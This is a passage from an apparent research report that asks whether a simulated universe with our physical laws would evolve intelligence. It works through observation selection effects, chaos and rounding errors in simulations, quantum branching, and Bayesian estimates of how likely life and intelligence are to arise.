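# Would intelligence be expected to evolve in a simulated universe? The argument from our own existence

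## The argument from our own existence

Life began in our universe, and on at least one planet it evolved into creatures able to reason about their own origin. It therefore seems that a computer simulation with the same physical laws and the same kind of starting state should also produce such creatures. This argument from our own existence is a form of anthropic reasoning, the study of how to draw conclusions from evidence that could be collected only if someone existed to collect it. The argument is best known for its use on the related question of how hard it would be to build a machine that thinks as well as a person.

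The argument resembles trust in a recipe. If a recipe once gave a good loaf, a baker who follows it again in a new kitchen expects another. The baker can be wrong if the first loaf was a fluke, or if the new kitchen lacks something that nobody wrote down, such as the wild yeast in the old kitchen's air.

With "intelligence" meaning human-level intelligence, the argument has these steps:

1. Intelligence arose in our universe.
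2. If intelligence arose in our universe, then universes with our laws and our kind of beginning are likely to produce it.
3. A faithful simulation of our universe has our laws and our kind of beginning.
4. Therefore a faithful simulation of our universe is likely to produce intelligence.

Premise 1 is almost certain. Premise 2 is open to the selection objection because it infers a high probability of success from one success. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, so anyone who asks will find that evolution succeeded in their own case, whether the odds were high or very low.

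The fidelity objection to premise 3 is that a simulation may leave out something that evolution needed. A program with finite memory has to approximate, and nobody has a full list of the physical details that mattered for the first cells or the first brains. Premise 3 becomes true by definition if a simulation counts as faithful only when it preserves everything that the evolution of intelligence depended on, but then the conclusion might not apply to any simulation that anyone could run.

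Either objection could hold without the other. A perfect simulation could fail to produce intelligence because our own history was a fluke, and a crude one could fail even if intelligence evolves on most planets with life in the real universe.

### Why observers always find that evolution succeeded

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because nobody observes places without observers. In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg describes it as a correlation between some property of a thing and the existence of an observer to notice it. He introduces the idea with a more familiar selection bias from the Second World War. Analysts counted the bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald advised them to armour the places where these planes had no holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

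Selection can distort evidence slightly or destroy it entirely. In a toy model of Sandberg's, a disaster strikes a planet with probability P and, if it strikes, makes the planet uninhabitable with probability Q. When the inhabitants of the surviving planets pool their fossil records, they find a past disaster on a fraction P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ) of their planets. If P is 50% and the disasters are harmless, they find the true figure of 50%. If nine in ten strikes are lethal, they find a disaster on only about 9% of planets. If every strike is lethal, they find none whatever the value of P, so their records carry no information about how common disasters are.

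The same limit applies to the evolution of intelligence. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) illustrates this with two scenarios. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and intelligence evolves on most planets with life. Under Hard Intelligence, there is no such path. Workable designs are rare, and evolution finds one only by extraordinary luck, on 1 in 10^1000 planets with life (an illustrative figure, not an estimate). Yet in both scenarios, every evolved civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors, because the planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence may have microbes or worms but have no one to observe the failure.

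The same problem affects everything else that intelligence required. Shulman and Bostrom say a selection effect might conceal the rarity of nervous systems, complex cells, the origin of life, the layout of the Solar System and even the laws of physics.

Their scenarios begin with planets that already have life. The chance per planet, p, is the probability that a suitable planet produces intelligence during its habitable lifetime, so it also depends on how likely life is to start there. Non-hard Intelligence is therefore compatible with a very small p if life seldom begins.

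### What the evidence does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should move someone between two hypotheses, A and B. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation, the ability of bats to steer by echoes, exists on 100% or on only 1% of the planets with observers like us. The starting odds are 1 to 1. This person then learns that Earth has echolocation. The discovery had probability 1 if echolocation is common and 0.01 if it is rare, so the likelihood ratio is 100 and the new odds are 100 to 1 that echolocation is common. The evidence counts in full because observers can exist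 without echolocation, so their existence does not guarantee that their planet has it.

An outsider who picked one living planet at random and found intelligence there would have overwhelming evidence for Non-hard Intelligence, with a likelihood ratio on the order of 10^1000. Humans did not pick Earth at random; they could only have begun on a planet where intelligence evolved. According to the selection objection, the relevant probability is that an evolved observer will find intelligence in its own planet's history. That probability is 1 under both scenarios, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

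This gives no support to Hard Intelligence either. Someone who started at 10 to 1 in favour of Non-hard Intelligence stays at 10 to 1, but can no longer offer human existence as the reason. The ratio of 1 is open to dispute because it follows from the Self-Sampling Assumption, one rule for reasoning about one's own existence. A rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, yields a ratio that strongly favours Non-hard Intelligence.

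### At least one intelligent species, or many

"Likely to produce intelligence" can mean that at least one intelligent species will probably appear, or that the expected number of such species is high. Suppose the simulation has M suitable planets, and each independently produces one intelligent species with probability p and otherwise produces none. The expected number of intelligent species is then M × p. The probability that every planet fails is (1 − p)^M, so the probability of at least one intelligent species is 1 − (1 − p)^M. The figures below use p = 1%.

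| Suitable planets (M) | Expected number of intelligent species | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

When the expected number of intelligent species is far below 1, it nearly equals the probability that at least one appears. When the expected number is exactly 1, the chance that none appears is still more than one in three.

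The gap becomes serious when p itself is uncertain. Suppose a simulation has 1,000 life-bearing planets, and someone gives equal credence to Hard Intelligence and to a version of Non-hard Intelligence in which 6 in 10 such planets produce intelligent species. The expected number of intelligent species is about 300, half of 600, but the probability of at least one is only about 50%, because all 1,000 planets would almost certainly fail if Hard Intelligence is true. Adding planets barely raises that probability, since under Hard Intelligence it would take something like 10^1000 of them to make success realistic.

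Premise 2 could also be true of whole universes but of little use to someone simulating a single planet. The real universe may contain so many suitable planets (N) that intelligence was nearly certain to arise somewhere, even if the probability p on each planet is tiny. For a simulation of one planet (M = 1), the probability of success is just p.

### Where the argument has been used

Most published versions of the argument are about building an intelligent machine, not about a simulated universe. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Moravec argued that intelligence need not be so hard to construct, because it had evolved independently in several branches of the animal kingdom. He compared this with flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it. In a later version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent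 Machines and Our Future* (1978), he stated the general principle that if something evolved naturally, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult.

As a general principle, Moravec's inference overlooks observation selection. Even if evolution produced intelligence only once in 10^1000 tries, the resulting intelligent beings would still be there to draw his conclusion. The comparison with flight fails for the same reason, since people could have existed on a planet without birds but not on one without intelligence. His examples of intelligence evolving in separate lineages are better evidence than the analogy, because human observers needed it to evolve in only one.

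Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, then people can produce artificial intelligence before long (within centuries). He noted that the argument could fail if evolution had help from a superintelligence or from nonmechanical processes, needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or needed enormous luck. The need for a complex history is a form of the fidelity objection, and the need for luck is central to the selection objection. Chalmers still thought the argument made at least a prima facie case.

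To strengthen the argument, he reworded the first premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", and he took this wording to exclude extraordinary luck, among other things. The change makes the logic cleaner but the premise harder to establish. The fact that humans exist isn't enough to establish it, because humans would also exist if evolution had produced them through extraordinary luck.

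Shulman and Bostrom separated two arguments that earlier writers had combined. According to the argument from problem difficulty, evolution's success in producing intelligence suggests that a workable design is not too hard to find, so engineers will probably find one by some method. According to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers could repeat the search itself by running genetic algorithms, programs that vary and select candidate solutions, on computers fast enough to match the work of natural selection in our past.

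Both arguments require that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. The argument from problem difficulty also requires some confidence in engineers' abilities, which Shulman and Bostrom point out must come from outside the evolutionary evidence. With enough of that confidence, the evolutionary evidence is unnecessary, since brilliant engineers could solve even problems that were extremely difficult for evolution. The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires a great deal of computing power. It requires far more if intelligence was hard to evolve, because the programmers would then have to simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets to get a reliable result.

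The argument from evolutionary algorithms is the closer of the two to the question of a simulated universe, but an engineer, unlike the simulator of our universe, is free to design an environment that favours intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom consider the objection that intelligence will evolve only in a lifelike environment. They reply that an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving would plausibly work better than a copy of nature. This reply is reasonable if the goal is to produce intelligence by any route, but it does not support premise 3, which concerns what our laws produce without intervention.

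Similar reasoning appears outside forecasts about machine intelligence. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay on a probability distribution that favours short computer programs, relies on the claim that agents with preferences are quite likely to appear in very simple simulated universes, such as the grid world of Conway's Game of Life. Our own existence supports that claim less directly, because those universes have different physical laws from ours.

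### An order for judging it

The first step is to specify the simulation, because an exact replay of our universe, a fresh run with different details and a coarse approximation call for different answers. People who disagree about the argument may have different simulations in mind. The next step is to ask what our existence shows about p, given the number of planets on which evolution had a chance to succeed. The answer depends on the rule for treating one's own existence as evidence, so it makes sense to choose a rule, or at least to see how much the answer depends on it, before turning to biology.

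The history of life can then add evidence, from how long intelligence took to appear and which traits evolved more than once. The fidelity of the simulation comes after the biology, because we have to know what evolution needed before we can tell whether a simulation left it out. Our existence provides the least evidence about worlds with other physical laws, so the report covers them once the case of our own laws is clear. A numerical estimate comes last, when there is a range of values for p and a definite M to put into 1 − (1 − p)^M.

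## Which simulation is meant

Proposals to simulate a universe fall into four kinds, and our own existence supports a different conclusion about each. An exact replay has our universe's laws and its exact starting state. A fresh run has the same laws and the same kind of starting state, but differs in the details of that state or in its random events. A coarse-grained simulation replaces fine physical detail with approximations that take less computation. A world with other laws differs from ours even in its basic rules of motion.

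| Kind of simulation | What must match our universe | What still needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | The laws and the complete starting state, plus the outcome of every random event if the laws involve chance | Whether anyone could know that state and compute from it without error |
| Fresh run | The laws and the general character of the starting state | The chance per planet (p) and the number of suitable planets (M) |
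| Coarse-grained simulation | Every feature of physics that the evolution of intelligence depended on | p, M and fidelity |
| World with other laws | Nothing in particular | Whether those laws permit intelligence, and how often they produce it |

Our existence settles the question only if the simulation is an exact replay of our universe. For a fresh run, it shows that our laws permit intelligence, but not how likely intelligence is to evolve. A coarse-grained simulation also faces the fidelity objection.

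Our existence is at most indirect evidence about whether intelligence would evolve in a simulated world with other laws. *The Simple World Hypothesis*, an online essay, ranks universes by the greatest complexity their laws could produce from any possible starting state. Our existence shows that our laws can produce intelligence from at least one starting state, but not that they would do so from a typical one.

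### The exact replay

Under deterministic laws, each state of the universe fixes the next. *From the universe to subsystems* (2016) gives the example that, in classical mechanics, the initial state of the universe determines how every coin toss will land. It also determines every mutation, drought and asteroid strike that shaped our ancestry. A simulation that runs the same laws from the same initial state would therefore produce our ancestors, and eventually us, at the same times.

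This result is the same for every value of p above zero. Even under Hard Intelligence, the replay produces intelligent life, because it repeats our lucky accidents. The selection objection therefore doesn't apply here. An anthropic rule is also unnecessary, because such rules help to choose between hypotheses about p.

The difficulty is that the simulator must have the full starting state. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, the computer scientist Aaronson describes the observable universe as a system of about 10^122 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. He calls this an upper bound, possibly an extremely loose one. A simulator inside our universe would have to reconstruct the universe's state laboriously, but he says simulators outside it would not, because they choose the initial conditions.

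Being able to choose the starting state is not enough to replay our universe, however. A system of 10^122 qubits has 2^(10^122) perfectly distinguishable states, so outsiders who pick a plausible-looking starting state without already knowing ours will almost certainly pick a different one and get a new run.

### How rounding errors turn a replay into a fresh run

Computers normally store numbers to a limited number of digits. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so dropping the remaining digits eventually changes the outcome.

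The planets are an example. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, cite about 5 million years as the time a small error in the Solar System takes to grow by a factor of e, or roughly 2.7. At that rate, an error of one metre becomes about 485,000 kilometres after 100 million years, more than the distance to the Moon. Over 4.5 billion years the growth factor would be about 10^391, although a real error stops growing once it is as large as the orbits themselves. To finish with the planets in the right places, a replay would therefore have to start with some 390 more correct digits than it ended with, while standard double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 in total.

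*Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) concludes that chaos makes it impossible to predict the planets' paths accurately beyond a few tens of millions of years. It also reports simulations showing that planets could collide or leave the system within 5 billion years.

Extra digits of precision make simulations more reliable, but slowly. Boekholt and colleagues simulated 1,212 systems of three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards one another. They ran each system forward until one body escaped, then backward for the same length of time. Newton's laws work equally well in reverse, so a sufficiently accurate calculation should return to its starting point. At roughly double precision, about half of the systems failed to return. According to the formula they fitted to their results, halving the failure rate takes about ten more digits of accuracy. For triples of giant black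 holes with no overall rotation, they estimated that up to 5% would need an accuracy finer than the Planck length, about 10^-35 metres.

Astronomers commonly hope that an inaccurately computed path stays close to a true path from a slightly different starting point, called a shadow orbit. If so, an inaccurate replay is a fresh run, following a history that our laws allow but not the one that happened. The three-body results are consistent with this: the least and most accurate calculations often gave different lifetimes for the same system, but the overall distributions of lifetimes were statistically indistinguishable. Boekholt and colleagues caution that the general assumption of shadow orbits still lacks a sound theoretical basis. Where it fails, the rounding errors have in effect changed the physics, and the simulation is coarse-grained.

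In larger simulations, too, small changes alter individual objects but leave the overall statistics stable. For *A Quantification of the Butterfly Effect in Cosmological Simulations* (2018), Genel, Bryan and colleagues ran copies of a simulated region of the universe that were identical except that particles were displaced by at most about 10^-7 parsecs, or 3 million kilometres, a tiny distance compared with a galaxy. After billions of simulated years, the same galaxy in two copies generally differed by 2–25%, depending on the property measured, while the statistics of the whole population stayed the same. With differences that large, a simulator could expect many stars like the Sun but would have no reason to expect the Sun itself to form.

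Kay, Deser and colleagues (2015), in *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project*, did something similar with a climate model. They ran it 30 times up to the year 2100, and 28 of the runs began with air temperatures that differed from the first run's by only about 10^-14 degrees. Within weeks the simulated atmospheres showed no trace of their shared starting conditions, and each run had its own weather. Yet every run warmed by about 5 degrees, with a spread of only 0.4 degrees.

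The evolution of intelligence might be like the 5-degree warming, which happened in every run, or like a particular storm, which happened in only one. Which it is depends on p, and the existence of chaos is not evidence for either. If most living planets produce intelligence, a fresh run will usually produce it too, though the intelligent species will not be ours. But if intelligence took a freak sequence of mutations, a fresh run will almost certainly not produce it, whereas a replay would.

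Some particular outcomes survive small changes in starting conditions. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) describes 1,600 simulations of the next 5 billion years, in which Mercury's starting position differed by 1.75 millimetres from one run to the next. Earth's orbit stayed within narrow bands in all of them. For three-body systems, *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) reports regular regions scattered among the chaotic ones, even when neighbouring starting positions lay only 1/320 of a Planck length apart. A tiny change in starting position alters the large-scale outcome in a chaotic region but not in a regular one. Nobody has a comparable map for the history of life, so we can't say which of its turning points a small error would have changed.

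A program that makes the same rounding errors in the same order still gives the same output every time. A second run would therefore exactly repeat the first simulation rather than our universe.

### Quantum physics: every branch or a single history

Unlimited precision would solve the rounding problem but not remove quantum chance. Quantum mechanics, as physicists normally use it, gives only probabilities for individual outcomes. Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* that these tiny uncertainties soon grow to everyday scales.

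They treat objects as colliding balls. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty in a ball's path by 1 + 2l/r, where l is the distance between collisions and r is the ball's radius. For billiard balls with a radius of 2.9 centimetres that travel a metre between collisions, the factor is about 70. The quantum uncertainty starts at 5 × 10^-17 metres, less than the width of a proton. After eight collisions the uncertainty is as large as the ball's radius, so quantum physics no longer determines which ball will be hit next. Bumper cars take 25 collisions to reach that point. Molecules in air, or in water at body temperature, take less than one.

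The two physicists also apply this to the coin toss. They estimate that molecular noise in the tosser's nerves shifts the timing by about a millisecond, enough to change the coin's rotation by half a turn. They offer this as a plausibility argument, and the model leaves out a great deal. Mutations also happen among jostling molecules in water, so if the estimate is even roughly right, quantum chance helped determine which mutations our ancestors had.

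Whether this prevents an exact replay depends on what the program computes. Physicists describe a quantum system by its wave function, which covers all of its possible outcomes and changes deterministically under the Schrödinger equation. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome happens, each in its own branch. A program that computes the whole wave function from our universe's starting state therefore contains every branch, including ours, so it is certain to contain intelligence, just as a classical replay is.

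Its starting state might even be easy to write down. The paper *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* argues that the wave function of the universe could have begun in a quite simple state. Small quantum fluctuations would then have grown until the wave function contained Earth in many different places. On this account, most of the information needed to describe our surroundings specifies which branch we are in, and someone simulating every branch can leave it out. But Aaronson estimates that simulating them all would take an ordinary computer about 2^(10^122) steps.

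A program that follows a single history has to select one outcome at each quantum event, usually with random numbers, and different selections lead to different histories. Such a program is a fresh run even when its laws and starting state match ours. To reproduce our history, the simulator would have to supply the actual outcome of every event, which would be playing back a recording. The same is true if the real universe has only one history and its quantum events are truly random. Other interpretations, such as Bohmian mechanics, restore determinism by giving particles definite positions that the wave function alone doesn't specify, and a replay would have to copy those positions too.

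We can be certain that the whole wave function contains intelligence without being certain that a particular branch does. *Many Worlds in Context* (2009) explains why with a thought experiment that involves no quantum physics. Someone copies a person many times and puts each copy in a numbered room. The experimenter knows in advance that every room will be occupied, but each copy, before reading the number on the door, can only assign an equal probability to every room. Similarly, someone who simulates all branches knows that ours is among them, but someone who simulates one randomly selected branch must ask how likely it is to contain intelligence.

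*Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a reply to the paper on the universe's information, asserts that most branches can be expected to contain no observers and calls this an obvious consequence of the simple-universe view. But the claim depends on p. If intelligence evolves on a sizable fraction of suitable planets, almost every branch with many such planets will contain observers.

### A universe, a planet or a few organisms

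A simulator also has to decide how much of the world to include and when to begin. A simulation of a whole universe from its beginning has to form galaxies, stars and habitable planets before evolution can start. For a simulation of one planet, the simulator supplies the habitable planet, and for one of only organisms and their surroundings, the simulator supplies life as well.

The effect on the odds can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 suitable planets produces a first cell, and that 1 in 100 planets with a first cell goes on to produce intelligence. The chance per planet, p, is then 1 in 100,000. A simulation of one suitable but lifeless planet has that chance of producing intelligence, while a simulation of the same planet that begins with a first cell has a 1 in 100 chance. Either could be described as "the evolution of intelligence on an Earth-like planet", but the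 second is a thousand times more likely to succeed because the simulator supplied the first cell. A whole-universe simulation has no such advantage, but it may make up for that with a very large M.

It makes sense for engineers to provide such advantages. Shulman and Bostrom note that computers run on electricity, so engineers trying to evolve an intelligent program don't need to reinvent the chemistry cells use to obtain energy. They might skip even more by starting with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. But nervous systems appeared only once in Earth's history, according to Shulman and Bostrom, and could have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. Even if a simulation that starts with neurons produced intelligence every time, we would still not know whether our laws often produce neurons.

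The 1,600 simulations of Earth's orbit have a milder version of the same gap. Each began with today's planets in place. They are good evidence that an Earth like ours keeps its orbit, but they were not designed to show how often such a planet forms.

A simulation that starts later has more of our history built in. One that begins with living humans contains intelligence from the start, so intelligence doesn't have to evolve. A simulation that begins with a careful copy of the young Earth is harder to judge. It would preserve large features such as the oceans, the Moon and the mix of chemical elements. If our luck lay in one of those features, the copy shares it, and its chance of evolving intelligence is higher than p, the chance for an average suitable planet. If our luck lay in a chance meeting of molecules a hundred million years later, small differences between the copy and the original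 would probably have changed events enough by then to prevent that meeting.

### Defending the replay and concluding about the fresh run

The phrase "a universe with our laws and our beginning" can mean either an exact replay or a fresh run, and arguments often go wrong by switching between them. Suppose a critic says that human intelligence may have been a fluke. A defender replies that the same laws acting on the same starting state must give the same result, which is correct if the laws are deterministic, and concludes that simulated universes with physics like ours will usually contain intelligence. This conclusion is about all the histories that could follow from similar beginnings, but the reply was about only one. Premise 2 of the four-step argument concerns universes with our *kind* of beginning, so the certainty of a replay's outcome does not support it.

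Setting p to 1 in 10^1000 exposes the mistake. The defence of the replay still works at that value, so it can't be a reason to think that p is any higher.

The same mistake can be made with the quantum wave function. The whole wave function must include our branch, but it doesn't follow that a simulated history will probably contain observers. Our branch would be in the wave function even if nearly all the others had no observers.

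The selection objection is a serious challenge to someone who expects intelligence in a fresh run, but critics can make the reverse mistake of using it against a true exact replay, where it has no force. To challenge the replay, they have to argue that the laws are not deterministic, that nobody could obtain the starting state, or that no computer could compute what follows from it accurately enough.

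## How much our existence shows, given the size of the universe

Whether a new run of the simulation will produce intelligence depends on p, the chance that intelligence evolves on a given suitable planet. Our existence shows that p is above zero, but whether it shows anything more depends on how many suitable planets there were. If p is one in a million, intelligence would be very unlikely to appear in a universe with ten suitable planets, but we would expect it in a universe with a billion.

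### The likelihood of at least one success

If the universe has N suitable planets, the probability that at least one produces intelligence is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula used earlier for a simulation of M planets. Here the formula is a likelihood, because it gives the probability that anyone exists for each value of p.

The table compares p = 1% with p = one in a million.

| Suitable planets (N) | Chance of a success if p = 1% | Chance of a success if p = one in a million | Likelihood ratio |
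|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0001% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% | 6,340 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 1% | 100 |
| 1 million | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 100 million | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1 |

Our existence favours the higher value of p by 10,000 to 1 if there is only one suitable planet, but favours neither value if there are 100 million. With N suitable planets, our existence is strong evidence only against values of p far below 1/N, so it counts strongly against fewer values in a larger universe.

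The selection objection fully works only if the universe has roughly 10^1000 living planets or more. Its likelihood ratio of 1 between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence assumes that both scenarios produce observers somewhere. Under Hard Intelligence, a universe with 10^21 living planets would have only a 10^-979 chance of containing any observers, so our existence would be overwhelming evidence against that scenario.

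Some people argue that our existence cannot be evidence, because we already know that we exist and this fact therefore has probability 1 on every hypothesis. The argument is associated with the physicist Brandon Carter. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) treats it as a case of the problem of old evidence, the puzzle of how an already known fact can support a hypothesis under Bayes' rule. The paper rejects Carter's conclusion, using a counterexample from the philosopher Juhl in which our existence is evidence against the hypothesis that an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago. A common remedy, adopted in Bradley's *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects* (2009), is to ask how probable the fact would have been if we had not known it. The likelihood above uses the same approach.

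### The sleeper and the urn

Balbi and Lingam's *Beyond Mediocrity* (2023) uses this likelihood to study the origin of life. There, p is the chance that life begins on a habitable planet, and N is the number of habitable planets in the Milky Way.

They explain the selection effect with an urn that holds many red and white balls in unknown proportions. If someone draws one ball and it is white, it is reasonable to guess that most of the balls are white. In the second version, a person sleeps while someone else draws balls, and wakes only when the first white ball comes out. The sleeper sees a white ball whether nearly all the balls are white or hardly any are. A larger urn lowers the smallest proportion of white balls that fits this observation, which is about 1/N for an urn of N balls, but it gives the sleeper no reason to think that white balls are common.

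The story counts against a popular argument that life must be common because there are so many planets. To see how much the evidence does show, Balbi and Lingam started from three priors, a prior being the probabilities that someone assigns before considering the evidence:

- The optimistic prior is uniform, so p is as likely to lie between 0.8 and 0.9 as between 0 and 0.1.
- The agnostic prior is log-uniform. It gives equal weight to each power of ten, so p is as likely to lie between 10^-9 and 10^-8 as between 0.1 and 1.
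- The pessimistic prior is proportional to 1/p² and puts most of its weight on the smallest values allowed.

They cut off all three priors at 10^-15, then calculated a lower bound that p exceeds with 95% probability.

| | Optimistic | Agnostic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 4.9 × 10^-2 | 5.4 × 10^-15 | 1.0 × 10^-15 |
| After, if N = 10 | 1.1 × 10^-1 | 1.5 × 10^-2 | 5.1 × 10^-15 |
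| After, if N = 10^4 | 4.9 × 10^-2 | 5.5 × 10^-5 | 3.6 × 10^-15 |
| After, if N = 10^7 | 4.9 × 10^-2 | 1.0 × 10^-7 | 2.5 × 10^-15 |

(Their text gives 5.4 × 10^-7 for the agnostic at N = 10^7, but the table's figure is the one that follows from their formula.)

The optimist and the pessimist hardly change their minds, but the agnostic changes a great deal, especially if habitable planets are scarce. With only ten habitable planets, the agnostic's lower bound rises by more than twelve orders of magnitude. However, the agnostic's lower bound multiplied by N is always about 1, which amounts to predicting only that the galaxy has at least one planet with life, as the agnostic already knew.

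Nobody has a theory of the origin of life good enough to choose between these priors. The prior for intelligence should presumably put more weight on small values than the prior for life, because life has to begin before intelligence can evolve.

### From the real universe to a fresh run

The same reasoning gives the chance that a new run of M suitable planets produces intelligence at least once. This calculation is original to this report and uses the log-uniform prior without a cutoff.

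For a known p, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^M. Since p is unknown, we average this chance over the values of p, weighting each value by its prior, 1/p, times its likelihood, 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The total weight is the integral of [1 − (1 − p)^N]/p from 0 to 1. Substituting q for 1 − p turns the integrand into (1 − q^N)/(1 − q), which equals 1 + q + q² + … + q^(N−1). Integrating each term gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is the N-th harmonic number, H_N.

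The second step is to multiply the weight by the chance of success. The product of the two likelihoods can be split up:

(1 − q^M)(1 − q^N) = (1 − q^M) + (1 − q^N) − (1 − q^(M+N))

Each bracket on the right, divided by 1 − q, integrates to a harmonic number as before. Dividing the result by the total weight gives:

chance of at least one success = (H_M + H_N − H_{M+N}) / H_N

For N = 10^7, H_N is about 16.7. If the simulation has one planet, H_M is 1 and the other two terms in the numerator almost cancel, so the chance is 1/16.7, or about 6%. If the simulation has as many planets as the real universe, H_{M+N} exceeds H_N by about 0.7, and the chance is 16.0/16.7, or about 96%.

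| Simulated planets (M) | N = 10^7 | N = 10^21 | N = 10^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 15% | 3% |
| 10^7 | 96% | 34% | 7% |

When M is large but much smaller than N, the simulation's chance of success is roughly the number of zeros in M divided by the number of zeros in N. Our existence leaves p about equally likely to fall in each factor-of-ten range between 1/N and 1, and the simulation is likely to succeed only if p is above about 1/M.

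For any fixed M, the chance falls towards zero as N grows, because H_N grows without limit. The fall is slow, since H_N increases by only 2.3 each time N is multiplied by ten, and it continues towards zero only if p has no lower limit. With Balbi and Lingam's cutoff of 10^-15, a very large N makes the likelihood close to 1 for every allowed value of p, so the agnostic returns to the prior. The chance then levels off at about 3% for one simulated planet and 48% for 10^7. But a cutoff assumes that success can't be rarer than a certain figure, and that assumption needs support from biology.

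The other two priors give very different answers. At N = 10^7, the optimist's chance of success for one simulated planet is 50%. The pessimist's, with the cutoff at 10^-15, is about 1 in 11 million. Even for a run of equal size, the pessimist's chance is only 7%, because the pessimist concludes that the whole galaxy was lucky the first time. The 96% figure therefore depends heavily on the agnostic prior, and a simulation as large as the real universe would not necessarily succeed just because the real one did.

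### If life needs more than the observable universe

The observable universe contains about 10^22 stars, but the whole universe may be far larger. According to the widely accepted theory of inflation, space expanded exponentially for a brief period early in the universe's history. Totani (2019), in *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, calculates that if inflation lasted twice as long as needed to explain what astronomers see, the universe contains about 10^100 stars.

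Totani uses this to address a problem about how life began. Many biologists think it began with RNA, a chain of units called nucleotides that can both store information and speed up reactions. A chain probably needs at least 40 to 100 nucleotides to copy itself, but recent experiments that formed RNA without enzymes have conclusively produced chains of only about 10. Totani assumes that nucleotides join the chain one at a time, at random, which makes long chains very rare. Each position can hold any of four nucleotides, so only one in 4^L chains of length L has a particular sequence.

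With his standard assumptions, which include 10^25 available nucleotides on each habitable planet and one cycle of growth a year for 500 million years, these are the longest first chains that could be expected to form somewhere:

| Region searched | Stars | Length of first chain, in nucleotides |
|---|---|---|
| One planetary system | 1 | 21 |
| A galaxy | 10^11 | 27 |
| The observable universe | 10^22 | 32 |
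| After inflation twice as long as necessary | 10^100 | 66 |
| After inflation three times as long as necessary | 10^178 | 97 |

If life needs a chain of 40 nucleotides, it should arise about once per 10^39 stars. A new simulation the size of the observable universe would then have only about a 10^-17 chance of producing life, let alone intelligence. Our own existence would still be unsurprising, because the universe as a whole would contain many planets with life.

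Koonin (2007), in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation and the transition from chance*, considers an even more extreme possibility, eternal inflation, in which new regions of ordinary space keep forming forever. Every history that the laws of physics permit then happens infinitely many times. Koonin thinks this could solve a chicken-and-egg problem. Cells need complex proteins to copy their genes accurately, but making those proteins takes elaborate machinery that looks like a product of evolution. He suggests that a primitive system able to copy genes and make proteins came together by chance.

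He estimates that this would take about 1,800 nucleotides in the right order: 1,000 for a simple ribosome (the structure that assembles proteins), 300 for the molecules that bring it amino acids, and 500 for a gene that encodes a copying protein. Even with deliberately generous assumptions about how fast RNA forms, the probability of this happening anywhere in an observable universe like ours is below 10^-1018. In an infinite universe it is certain to happen somewhere.

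The two papers differ widely on simpler beginnings. Koonin estimated that one observable universe could produce a particular chain of about 102 nucleotides, while Totani estimated 32. Koonin assumed that long chains form as quickly as short ones and called this a gross overestimate. One observable universe could therefore produce a self-copying molecule of 100 nucleotides on Koonin's assumptions but almost certainly not on Totani's, so the uncertainty about chemistry is large enough to change the answer.

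Totani and Koonin both accept that a better chemical route to life would change the answer. Totani says he can't rule out a high rate of life on planets like Earth, because reactions whose products speed them up might build chains much faster than random growth. With a modest change to his model, in which a fifth of the chains survive from one cycle to the next and growth continues over five cycles, the observable universe can be expected to produce a chain of 42 nucleotides, enough for life by the more hopeful estimates. Koonin says that finding independently evolved life on several planets in our observable region would effectively rule out his proposal, as would showing how evolution could begin with something simpler.

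In a review published with Koonin's paper, Bapteste pointed out that natural selection needs only a population of imperfect copiers, which might be much simpler than Koonin's system and could have evolved into it step by step. Krakauer, another reviewer, objected that an infinite universe makes every level of complexity inevitable, so the same reasoning could "explain" the sudden appearance of a fully formed animal. Koonin argues in the paper that worlds whose life was assembled entirely by chance would be vastly rarer than worlds where a simple system appeared by chance and then evolved. Replying to Krakauer, he added that probabilities are easy to define in an infinite universe because they are the same as frequencies. His argument is reasonable, but it relies on comparing those frequencies, and cosmologists have not agreed on how to do that.

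Bapteste's objection seems the more important one. A vast universe makes our existence compatible with a tiny p, but it isn't evidence that p is tiny. The case for a tiny p rests on researchers' failure, so far, to find an easier route to life, and there may be one they haven't found yet. Still, anyone who thinks the universe is that large can't use our existence to dismiss a tiny p.

### This planet or some planet

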